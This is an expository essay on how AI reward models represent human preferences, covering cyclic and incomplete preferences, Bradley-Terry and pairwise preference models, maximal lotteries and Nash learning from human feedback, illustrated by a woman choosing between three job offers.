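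If a larger embedding only adds detail to a smaller one, a reward model can give the added detail no weight and reproduce its earlier scores, so the best possible fit can't get worse. A higher total loss must come from something else, such as limited data, incomplete training or a restriction on the scores. The theory gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns from more detailed embeddings, but not to withhold information from a reward model.

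Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has a utility function, so the preference cycles in their work also come from pooling different people's choices. The split into two kinds of loss uses only choice frequencies, so it applies equally to one person. But the experiments don't show how large the agreement loss is for a typical individual.

### Inferring values from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning system also has to account for people's mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including biases and errors. The system must infer both from behaviour alone.

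Suppose the woman always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. All the following accounts predict exactly these choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A most, then B, then C | Correctly, except between A and C |
| B most, then C, then A | Correctly, except between A and B |
| C most, then A, then B | Correctly, except between B and C |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | Perfectly |
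| To avoid making those choices | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always connects the two. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the system already knows what she would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the system does for her, some reward function would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

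The fourth account in the table gives her a reward function despite the cycle. It assigns 1 to A when the other offer is B, and 0 to A when the other offer is C. Redescribing the options this way can explain away any cycle. The account predicts her choices between the jobs she has faced, but it doesn't explain why she makes them or predict how she would choose if offered a new job.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last three accounts, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, which together determine the behaviour, so adding a few lines to its program gives a program for the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The absurd accounts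 need little more than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If someone pursues a goal with certain biases, we can reverse both the goal and the planner and get the same behaviour from a program that is hardly any longer.

A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally but don't prove it. The argument also depends on a reasonable programming language, because an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. Neither point affects the proof that all reward functions are compatible with the behaviour.

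People can judge what others want, so they must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a system needs them too. Asking the woman which of her choices was a mistake would help only if the system assumed her answer was reliable, because her answer is also behaviour that the system has to interpret.

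*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how much a system can infer about people's preferences once it has assumptions about why their choices depart from them. In one example, a person smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that treats every departure from her goals as random error would conclude that she wants to smoke. The paper instead models two common causes of inconsistency, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

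Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k set to 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so a person takes the $100. If the same amounts are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about $3.20 and $3.40, so she prefers the $110, but 30 days later she prefers the $100.

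In the model, someone walks through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. A naive person sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Given the person's route, the system calculates the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error.

In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took a longer route to eat at the vegetarian cafe once. The system gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the same three routes also thought she did. Neither figure is decisive, but counting her visits would have favoured the doughnut shop. A system without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as an error.

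The method works because the model assumes that she has a utility function behind her inconsistent choices and specifies how those choices depart from it. It treats her undiscounted utilities as her real preferences, and her stronger desire for a doughnut when it is nearby as a distortion. This too is a normative assumption, though many people would agree with it.

Undistorted preferences are harder to identify when the observed preferences form a cycle. Suppose A's pay score is 3.2 instead of 3 and the woman squares the gaps between jobs, which makes her prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A system could treat the squaring as a bias, give each gap its plain value, and conclude that A is the best job for her. Another system could predict the same choices but treat the squaring as part of what she cares about, because she thinks one large sacrifice is worse than several small ones. It would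 conclude that she has no overall ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more principled way to identify mistakes, which is to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. A system would then give more weight to a decision the woman made after a week of thought than to one made in a minute. This might reveal a ranking if her cycle came from comparing the offers hastily, but it wouldn't help if the cycle remained after a week of thought.

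*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops another unrealistic assumption, that a person already knows how to get what she wants. It studies a system that watches someone who is still learning to act well, gives guarantees for some methods, and proves that guarantees are impossible in other cases. But it still requires the learner's behaviour to improve by the standard of one underlying reward function, and someone whose preferences form a settled cycle may have no such function.

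### The case against a single utility function

The best-known argument that AI systems should not have utility functions comes from population ethics, a separate field that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Eckersley (2019) makes this argument in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The paper mentions Arrow's theorem but doesn't rely on it, because some of the theorem's assumptions may not apply to AI systems.

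In population ethics, several attractive principles together produce a cycle. Roughly, adding people with worthwhile lives while making everyone else happier doesn't seem to make a population worse, and sharing the welfare more equally can seem to make it better. These steps can lead from a small, very happy population to a huge one whose members have lives barely worth living. Yet many people judge the small population better.

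Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback would not solve this problem. The people who supervise the system hold the same conflicting principles, and their choices between pairs of outcomes will reflect the conflict. Any utility function the system derives from those choices must violate at least one of the principles. Since there is no consensus about which one to give up, Eckersley thinks systems that make high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives instead.

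This argument doesn't show that individuals have cyclic preferences about jobs or chatbot responses, and it has little bearing on ordinary choices, where the stakes are lower and only one person's view matters. But Eckersley's two theorems about uncertainty concern only orderings, so they also apply to the woman's cyclic preferences.

The first theorem allows the system to leave some comparisons undecided. It has to leave at least two of the three comparisons in the cycle undecided. If it accepts that A is better than B and B is better than C, transitivity makes A better than C, so the third comparison can't stay open.

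In the second theorem, the system assigns probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one preference in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each preference add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n preferences, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is one third for the woman's three jobs. A system that gave equal probability to her rankings by pay, interest and free time would reach this limit. The fitted Bradley-Terry model is less accurate than that system, because it predicts that she will go against each preference half the time.

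Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the values of individuals. They describe utility functions as at best approximate representations of human preferences, mainly because people's values may have no common measure, which leaves some comparisons unsettled. They also argue that a system needs to understand a person's reasons in order to predict which new options she would accept. For example, a system that knows only how she scored three jobs can only guess whether she would accept a fourth.

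They therefore consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. A general assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant does. This avoids treating a fitted score as everything the woman wants. But an assistant that chooses between jobs for her would still need a way to decide, and a standard such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether A or C is more helpful.

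Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge why reward functions are popular. A complete list of someone's preferences would be enormous and give no guidance about new options. A reward function is compact and can score options that nobody has compared.

### One score as an approximation

Developers can accept all of this and still use one score per option. They need the scores to be useful, and a few cycles may not matter much if most differences between options are clear.

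Suppose the woman gets a fourth offer, D, which she chooses over any of the others only one time in ten. If the system asks about all six pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and puts D 2.2 points lower. These scores predict exactly how often she chooses D over each of the others, but they lose her preferences among A, B and C. A system that used these scores would never recommend D and would treat the other three jobs as equally good.

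This outcome is reasonable if her preferences within the cycle are weak, but poor if she firmly prefers C to A and the system has to choose between those two. The approximation would also be worse if the system had asked about some pairs more often than others.

Bradley-Terry models work well in practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models using only the Bradley-Terry objective, on 26 million carefully selected comparisons. Their best model, with eight billion parameters, beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. They found that changing the objective or design of an earlier family of models gave no consistent improvement. Better data gave consistent improvement, and human checking contributed the most to it.

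These results suggest that poor data had limited earlier reward models more than the assumption of a single score. But they are weak evidence about cycles, partly because of how the researchers selected the data. They kept many comparisons automatically because an existing reward model scored the preferred response higher. Those comparisons can't form a cycle, because the model gives each response one score. For an experimental model, the researchers also reversed the labels on some of the comparisons they had discarded, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If any of those labels were part of a genuine cycle, this process would have removed the cycle along with the errors.

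The experimental model scored 79.8 on the benchmark that tests agreement with real human preferences, so it still disagreed with people fairly often. Here too, the score doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from careless labels, differences between people, or cyclic preferences.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why reward models work in practice. When the training data cover every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their total share of wins, a form of Borda count. This can give an unexpected ranking even without a cycle. Suppose someone chooses A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent, and B over C 95 per cent. She usually prefers A to either of the others, but B gets the highest score because its shares add up to 1.40 and A's to only 1.10.

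The problem disappears if the data contain exactly one answer for each pair. Each comparison is then a complete win or loss, so an option that beats all the others has the most wins and gets the highest score. If the answers form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers usually collect data this way because a second label for each comparison would double the cost. They call the good result "largely incidental" and suggest that developers who collect several labels per comparison should replace them with the majority label.

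The guarantee requires that somebody compare every pair of responses and that the answers contain a ranking or a winner to recover. Some public data sets contain only two responses to each prompt, so they can't contain a cycle, but the reward model then has to estimate how either response compares with a third. A cycle among three responses contains neither a ranking nor a winner, and the reward model gives all three the same score.

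The guarantee is also about the recorded answers, which may not be typical of the person who gave them. If the woman judges each pair once, by a criterion picked at random, her answers form a ranking two times in three, and the scores then match every answer she gave. The system has a 15 per cent chance of learning each of ABC, BCA and CAB, and a 7 per cent chance of learning each of the other three rankings.

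## Learning pairwise preferences without a utility function

A single score for each option can't represent a cycle, but a pairwise preference function v(x,y), which gives the strength of preference for x over y, can. The additive difference model and regret theory are psychological theories about the form of this function. A learning system doesn't need such a theory, but it needs a function flexible enough to fit the choices and a way to pick an option from the learned preferences.

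Any complete preferences over a finite list have a pairwise preference function. We can set v(x,y) to 1 if the person prefers x, −1 if she prefers y, and 0 if she is indifferent. As *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes, Shafer proved in 1974 that continuous and complete preferences over an infinite set have one too. Neither result requires transitivity. But because v exists under such weak conditions, we need further assumptions to infer how she would compare a new option or a gamble.

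### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

The economist Peter Fishburn supplied such assumptions for lotteries in 1982, developing an idea of Germain Kreweras. In skew-symmetric bilinear utility, "skew-symmetric" means that v(x,y) = −v(y,x), and "bilinear" means that a person compares two lotteries by averaging v over all the pairs of prizes they could give her. If lottery p yields x with probability p(x), and lottery q yields y with probability q(y), then

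v(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) v(x,y), summed over all x and y

Suppose the woman with three job offers prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a strength of 1. She compares a coin toss between A and C with getting B for certain. Half the time she gets A, which beats B by 1, and half the time she gets C, which loses to B by 1. The average is zero, so she is indifferent between the toss and B.

Expected utility is the special case in which v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), since the average is then the difference between the two expected utilities. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that preferences over lotteries take Fishburn's more general form if and only if they meet three conditions:

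- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities don't overturn a strict preference.
- Convexity: if she prefers both p and q to r, she prefers any mixture of p and q to r, and similarly for lotteries she likes less than r or exactly as much.
- Symmetry: a technical condition on indifference, which reflects the idea that p is better than q by exactly as much as q is worse than p.

Fishburn wasn't sure whether symmetry was a convention or a hypothesis that experiments could test. Adding transitivity and independence to the three conditions gives expected utility theory again. Without those two conditions, her preferences among the jobs can form a cycle, and she can still compare any two lotteries over the jobs.

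### Turning responses into vectors

A language model can give too many different responses for anyone to write v as a table. Early pairwise models gave a language model two responses in the same input and had it predict the better one. The prediction could change with the order of the responses. Comparing 100 responses with each other also took 4,950 runs, one for each pair.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It reads each response once and turns it into a vector, a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the strength of preference is

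v(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping x and y always reverses the sign of v. The logistic function then turns v into the probability of choosing x, as in the Bradley-Terry model. That model is the special case where the second number is always 1 and the first is the score r, so the formula becomes r(x) − r(y).

The vectors can represent cycles because they can point in any direction. If they all have length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and v(x,y) is the sine of the angle from x anticlockwise to y. A response therefore beats every other response less than half a turn ahead of it. With A, B and C spaced evenly around the circle, each job beats the next by 0.87, so the woman chooses it 70 per cent of the time. The model also multiplies v by a factor that it calculates from the prompt. A factor of 0.8 would reproduce the choices in the last section, where she picked each job over the next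 two times in three. If all the points lie within half a circle, there is no cycle, and their order along the arc is an ordinary ranking.

With longer vectors, the system adds up the results from several circles. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n numbers can reproduce any table of preference strengths among n options. The system needs only one run per response. It then combines the vectors for each pair it compares, which takes only a few multiplications.

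To test the General Preference Model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected groups of responses and changed the quality used to judge them between comparisons, so that the preferences formed a cycle. The model predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in all four data sets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 62.9 per cent. A Bradley-Terry model could have predicted at most 67 per cent, because any ranking gets at least one comparison in a cycle of three wrong.

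This confirms that the model can learn cycles in practice as well as in theory. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict unfamiliar cycles, because the researchers tested it on the same data sets they had trained it on, though they report using different pairs. The cycles came from switching criteria, and no person had expressed them. Zhang and colleagues also present some individual examples that they consider cyclic without any switch.

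### Separating the ranking from the cycle

With only two numbers per response, the General Preference Model can't represent a cycle together with an option that beats everything in it. Suppose a fourth job, D, is better than A, B and C. All three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of D, but then they couldn't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves this and shows that four numbers are enough. It also argues that longer vectors can fail for some cycles, but that proof assumes the cycle's vectors are already fixed. A model that can adjust them can represent both the cycle and D's advantage over all three jobs.

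The paper's own solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

v(x,y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x,y)

Here r is a score like the one in a Bradley-Terry model, and c is a vector product like the one in the General Preference Model. The vectors have length 1, which limits the size of c, so D can beat the other jobs if its score is high enough.

A theorem from game theory justifies splitting v in this way. If r(x) is the average of v(x,w) over every option w, the remainder c averages zero for each option, and no other split has this property. For example, the woman's earlier weights were 40 per cent for pay, 35 for interest and 25 for free time. If we measure each preference by the weight in favour minus the weight against, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. The values of r are then 3.3 for A, 6.7 for B and −10 for C.

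| Comparison | Strength of preference | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

The scores alone rank B first, although she prefers A to B. The scores are a form of Borda count, so they also depend on which jobs are on the list.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. If A beat C by 10 points instead of losing by 20, the woman would have the transitive ranking ABC, but her preferences would still have a cyclic part of 23.3. It would be zero only if A beat C by exactly 80, the sum of the other two gaps. A cyclic part in a trained model therefore does not prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

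The trained model may not separate the two parts cleanly either. The theory requires its vectors to average to zero, but in one trained version the average was about (0.13, −0.51), far from zero for vectors of length 1. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the cyclic part may contain some of the ranking.

### What the benchmark gains show

Both papers tested their models on RewardBench, in which a model must identify the better of two responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also used RewardBench 2, where the model must usually pick the best of four. The table gives the average accuracy of the best version of each model, built on either Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, or the larger Llama-3.1-8B from Meta.

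| Benchmark and language model | Source | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | |
| RewardBench, Gemma | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | |
| RewardBench, Llama | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
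| RewardBench 2, Gemma | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain, 7.4 points for Gemma, fell to 1.2 in the second experiment, mainly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model scored almost five points higher. With two or four numbers per response, the General Preference Model scored between 80 and 81 in both experiments.

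The hybrid model scored higher in each of its comparisons, but only by about a point. The length limit on the vectors is supposed to help, yet removing it raised one Llama version's score from 70.7 to 71.3, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

Pairwise models have also had mixed results when used to train language models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, Zhang and colleagues found that training with the General Preference Model gave higher win rates than training with Bradley-Terry. But the responses were also longer, and AI judges tend to favour longer responses. When the benchmark corrected for length, Bradley-Terry did better in all four comparisons after the final round of training.

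On this corrected measure, the hybrid model with Gemma as the preference model reached 43.0 per cent, compared with 40.1 for Bradley-Terry and 40.3 for the General Preference Model. Phasing in the cyclic part raised this to 44.8. The schedule's formula gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round, 29 per cent of its full weight in the second and 42 per cent in the third. In a test with Llama, emphasising the cyclic part early made the results worse. So it is hard to attribute the best result to better treatment of cycles.

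None of these gains shows that individual people have cyclic preferences. A test with two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle, and neither can a question with one correct answer out of four. A pairwise model may also do better on preferences that are transitive but don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Evidence about individuals has to come from repeated choices by the same person, as in the experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed.

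Developers can also treat cycles as a problem with the data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues correct or down-weight comparisons if they create cycles that conflict with a model checked against human judgements. They accept that preferences are partly intransitive, but keep Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation.

### Choosing when every option loses to another

With a reward model, the system can simply pick the option with the highest score. If the woman's preferences form a cycle, every job loses to another, so v doesn't identify a best one. Game theory offers a solution that uses chance.

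In one zero-sum game, two players each name a job, and the first player wins v(x,y) points from the second. As in rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always names the same job will lose to a player who expects it. But by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game always has a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for naming each job, that no job beats on average. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the use of this strategy in voting, where it is called a maximal lottery, to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

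Suppose A beats B by a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c, and let the lottery pick the jobs with probabilities P(A), P(B) and P(C). Its average results are:

- against A: c·P(C) − a·P(B)
- against B: a·P(A) − b·P(C)
- against C: b·P(B) − c·P(A)

None of these may be negative. If we weight them by P(A), P(B) and P(C) and add them up, we get the lottery's result against itself, which must be zero. So every job with a positive probability must have a result of exactly zero. All three probabilities are positive, since any one job loses to another, and a lottery over only two loses to the better of them. Setting the results to zero gives P(C)/P(B) = a/c and P(A)/P(C) = b/a, and therefore

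P(A) : P(B) : P(C) = b : c : a

With the woman's strengths of 30, 50 and 20, the lottery picks A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Each job's probability depends on how strongly she prefers one of the other two jobs to the other. B has the lowest probability even though it has the highest average score.

If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. Adding an option that loses to the lottery on average also leaves the lottery unchanged. Adding a job just below A on every criterion broke the three-way tie under the Borda count, but the maximal lottery still gives A, B and C a third each. The new job gets zero probability because it loses to this mixture on average.

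The probabilities depend on how we measure the strength of a preference. If we count only the direction of each preference, the woman's lottery also gives each job a probability of one third. We may not be able to tell from her choices between jobs which measure is right.

### Nash learning and self-play

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. The system first learns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. It then looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. If two players both use this policy, neither can do better by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits earlier work by Wang and colleagues with first considering this kind of learning.

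Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also pulls the result away from the maximal lottery and towards what the original model tended to produce.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this approach to a reward model. One is that the learned preference between two responses depends much less on which other comparisons are in the data. In the last section's example, extra questions about A and C could reverse the woman's fitted ranking, but they would only make a pairwise model's estimate for A and C more precise. If the system never asked about that pair, it would still have to guess her preference.

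The other reason is stability. In their example, three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, have preferences that together form a cycle. A reward model favours one response, and a tiny change in the numbers can change which one. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of about a third, and the same change shifts these probabilities only slightly.

Self-play preference optimisation, introduced by Wu and colleagues, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, a response y becomes more likely if it does well against the current policy:

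new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × chance that y beats the current policy)

The number η sets the step size. Suppose the system starts with equal probabilities for the woman's three jobs. B does best against this mixture, so its probability rises most, even though the maximal lottery picks B least often. As B becomes more common, A does better because it beats B, and a more common A then helps C. The probabilities can keep cycling this way. Their average over T rounds is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium as T grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the experiments in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* ran for only three rounds, so we can infer little from this guarantee about the models they produced. Munos and colleagues designed a different algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges without averaging, at least in the simplified setting they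 analyse.

### A lottery for one person

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that maximal lotteries are well suited to aligning language models, where the preferences come from many people. Brandl and Brandt also defend them for a single person with cyclic preferences. They argue that she could choose her most preferred lottery and would then have no reason to exchange it. On their view, the money pump works only because she gets the options a few at a time and can never choose from all the lotteries over them.

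This defence works only until the draw. If the woman draws A, she still prefers C to A, so a recruiter could start charging her for swaps the next day. The same is true if she draws B or C. She could resolve in advance to keep whatever job she draws, but Gustafsson's objection to such plans would still apply.

Even before the draw, the lottery is less attractive than "most preferred" suggests. Its average result against each job is zero, so she is indifferent between the lottery and each of A, B and C. Its only advantage over the jobs is that she prefers nothing to it.

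The probabilities also change in ways she wouldn't expect. Suppose her preference for A over B grows from 30 points to 80. The probability that she gets A falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and the probability that she gets C rises from 30 to 53 per cent. This would make sense in a game, because an opponent would now be more tempted to play A, and C beats A. But the woman has no opponent, so that reason for giving her A less often doesn't apply.

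The argument also assumes that she compares lotteries as Fishburn's theory requires. A system that has seen only her choices between jobs has no evidence that she does. She might hate to leave her career to chance, and prefer any of the three jobs to a lottery over them. If so, she doesn't want the lottery, even if v predicts all her choices between jobs.

A lottery is easier to justify for a group than for one person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement, and Munos and colleagues like that each type of person sometimes gets a response they favour. The woman has no similar reason to let each of her criteria decide some of the time. If the draw gives her C, she has the most free time and the worst pay for as long as she keeps the job, and having had a chance at better pay does little to make up for that.

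Mixtures make more sense when a person can have some of each option. Brandl and Brandt's main example is a national budget, where delegates with cyclic preferences over several proposals can adopt a weighted average of them. Likewise, if the woman could split her week between the three jobs, she might compromise instead of gambling, and spend half of it on A, a fifth on B and the rest on C. But the theory would then assume that a second day in the same job is worth as much to her as the first, and that no two jobs go especially well together. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge the same limits for budgets.

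## Incomplete preferences and learning several utilities for one person

A pairwise preference function has to record either a preference between jobs A and C or indifference. The woman with three job offers may have neither. She may know that A pays better and C leaves her more free time, but still not know after a week of thought which she would rather have. A system could then try to learn several conflicting utilities for her, such as one for pay and one for free time, instead of a single utility.

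### The small-improvement test

A person's preferences are incomplete when she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. We can distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose the woman has no preference between jobs A and C, and the company offering A raises the salary by £500. She prefers the improved job, A+, to A. If she had been indifferent between A and C, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to C, so if she still has no preference between A+ and C, she was not indifferent.

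The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published a version and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to value instead of preference, using the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

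The test relies on transitivity, so it can mislead when transitivity is in doubt. Someone with a single utility function who can't detect differences of less than one point would also pass it. Suppose A is worth 5 points to her, C 5.8 and A+ 6.2. She notices that A+ is better than A, but can't tell either of them from C.

A second improvement distinguishes the two cases. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, it must be worth more than 7.2, so she will notice that it is better than C. Two noticeable improvements are always enough for this person, because C can't be more than one point above A. A woman torn between pay and free time, however, might turn down several noticeable pay rises without getting any closer to a decision.

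### Unresolved conflict and parity

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) describes three common explanations of why some options are hard to compare. One option may be better, or the two may be equal, but we don't know which. They may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Or "better" may be too vague to give an answer, as "bald" is for some people with thinning hair.

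Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986), as Chang summarises it, instead treats incomparability as an unresolved conflict between the considerations that matter. The conflict leaves three verdicts admissible: that A is better, that C is better, and that they are equal. On this view, the woman could take A for the pay without having decided that pay matters more than free time.

Chang proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. But they still seem comparable. To show this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable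 with the last sculptor. If a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor before, and so on back to Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument looks like the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If "comparable" is vague, small steps can lead from a true statement to a false one. If the term is precise, anyone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable has no reason to accept that small differences never matter.

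The dispute is hard to settle by watching what people choose, because options that are on a par and those that are incomparable both pass the small-improvement test. Chang thinks the difference matters because a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. She also doubts that standard utility functions could model parity, since one number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

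However, a person may still have a preference between two things that are on a par in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two jobs could then be on a par even though the woman firmly and reasonably prefers one, and a system that serves her should follow that preference.

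### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, but a set of utility functions can. If a preference relation is transitive and every option is at least as good as itself, then even if the relation is incomplete, there is a set of utility functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y.

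For each option z, the proof uses a function that equals 1 for every option at least as good as z and 0 for the others.

- Suppose x is at least as good as y. Whenever y is at least as good as some z, transitivity makes x at least as good as z too. So no function gives y a higher number than x.
- Suppose x is not at least as good as y. The function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x, so the functions don't all favour x.

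If the list of options is finite, we can add to each function's value at x a small multiple of the number of options that x is at least as good as. The woman then prefers x to y exactly when every function ranks x higher.

Binder credits Robert Aumann with studying utility without assuming completeness in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the idea to lotteries, where each function in the set is an expected utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities with several components as one alternative to a single reward function.

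If the woman's three criteria are her set of utilities, she prefers one job to another only when all three agree. For each pair of jobs, two criteria favor one job and the third favors the other, so she doesn't prefer any job to another. May's rule requires only two of the three criteria to agree, so it produces a cycle from the same rankings.

A set of utility functions can't represent a cycle, because no function in the set can. So this approach suits a woman who is torn between the jobs, but it misdescribes one whose three firm preferences form a cycle.

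Gaps in her preferences also give little information about what causes them. If one function ranked the jobs ABC and another ranked them CBA, the two would leave the same three pairs unranked as her actual criteria do. A system that knew only that she can't compare the jobs could not work out that she cares about three things, or what they are.

### Choices made with a varying weight

People with incomplete preferences still have to choose, and annotators often have no way to say that they can't compare two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model what happens when someone in this position must pick. They assume that she has two utilities, u₁ and u₂, and combines them as

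w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

The weight w is hidden and changes a little each time she chooses. Let d₁ and d₂ be the leads of option x over option y on the two utilities, t the average weight on u₁, and τ the standard deviation of the weight. If the weight doesn't vary too much, the chance that she picks x is approximately

p(x,y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. It gives 50 per cent at 0, 84 per cent at 1 and 98 per cent at 2. The numerator is the average lead of x, and the denominator is how much that lead varies from one choice to the next, which depends on how far the two utilities disagree. If x leads by the same amount on both utilities, changing the weight doesn't change its lead.

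Suppose the woman cares only about pay and free time, and the scores in the job table are on a common scale. Her weight on pay averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table adds job A−, which scores 0.2 less than A on both criteria, and job A+, which scores 0.2 more than A on pay.

| Comparison | Lead on pay | Lead on free time | Average lead | Variation in the lead | Chance of choosing the first job |
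|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over A− | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| A over C | 2 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 75% |
| A+ over A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 100% |
| A+ over C | 2.2 | −1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 81% |

She always chooses A over A−, but she chooses A over C only when pay gets more than a third of the weight, which happens three times in four. A's average lead is the same in both comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model would have to predict that she chooses A equally often in both.

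The last two rows show the small-improvement test as frequencies. She would always accept the pay rise, yet it raises her chance of choosing A over C by only six percentage points. If her choices came from one score plus ordinary noise, an improvement she always accepts would make her almost certain to choose A+ over C.

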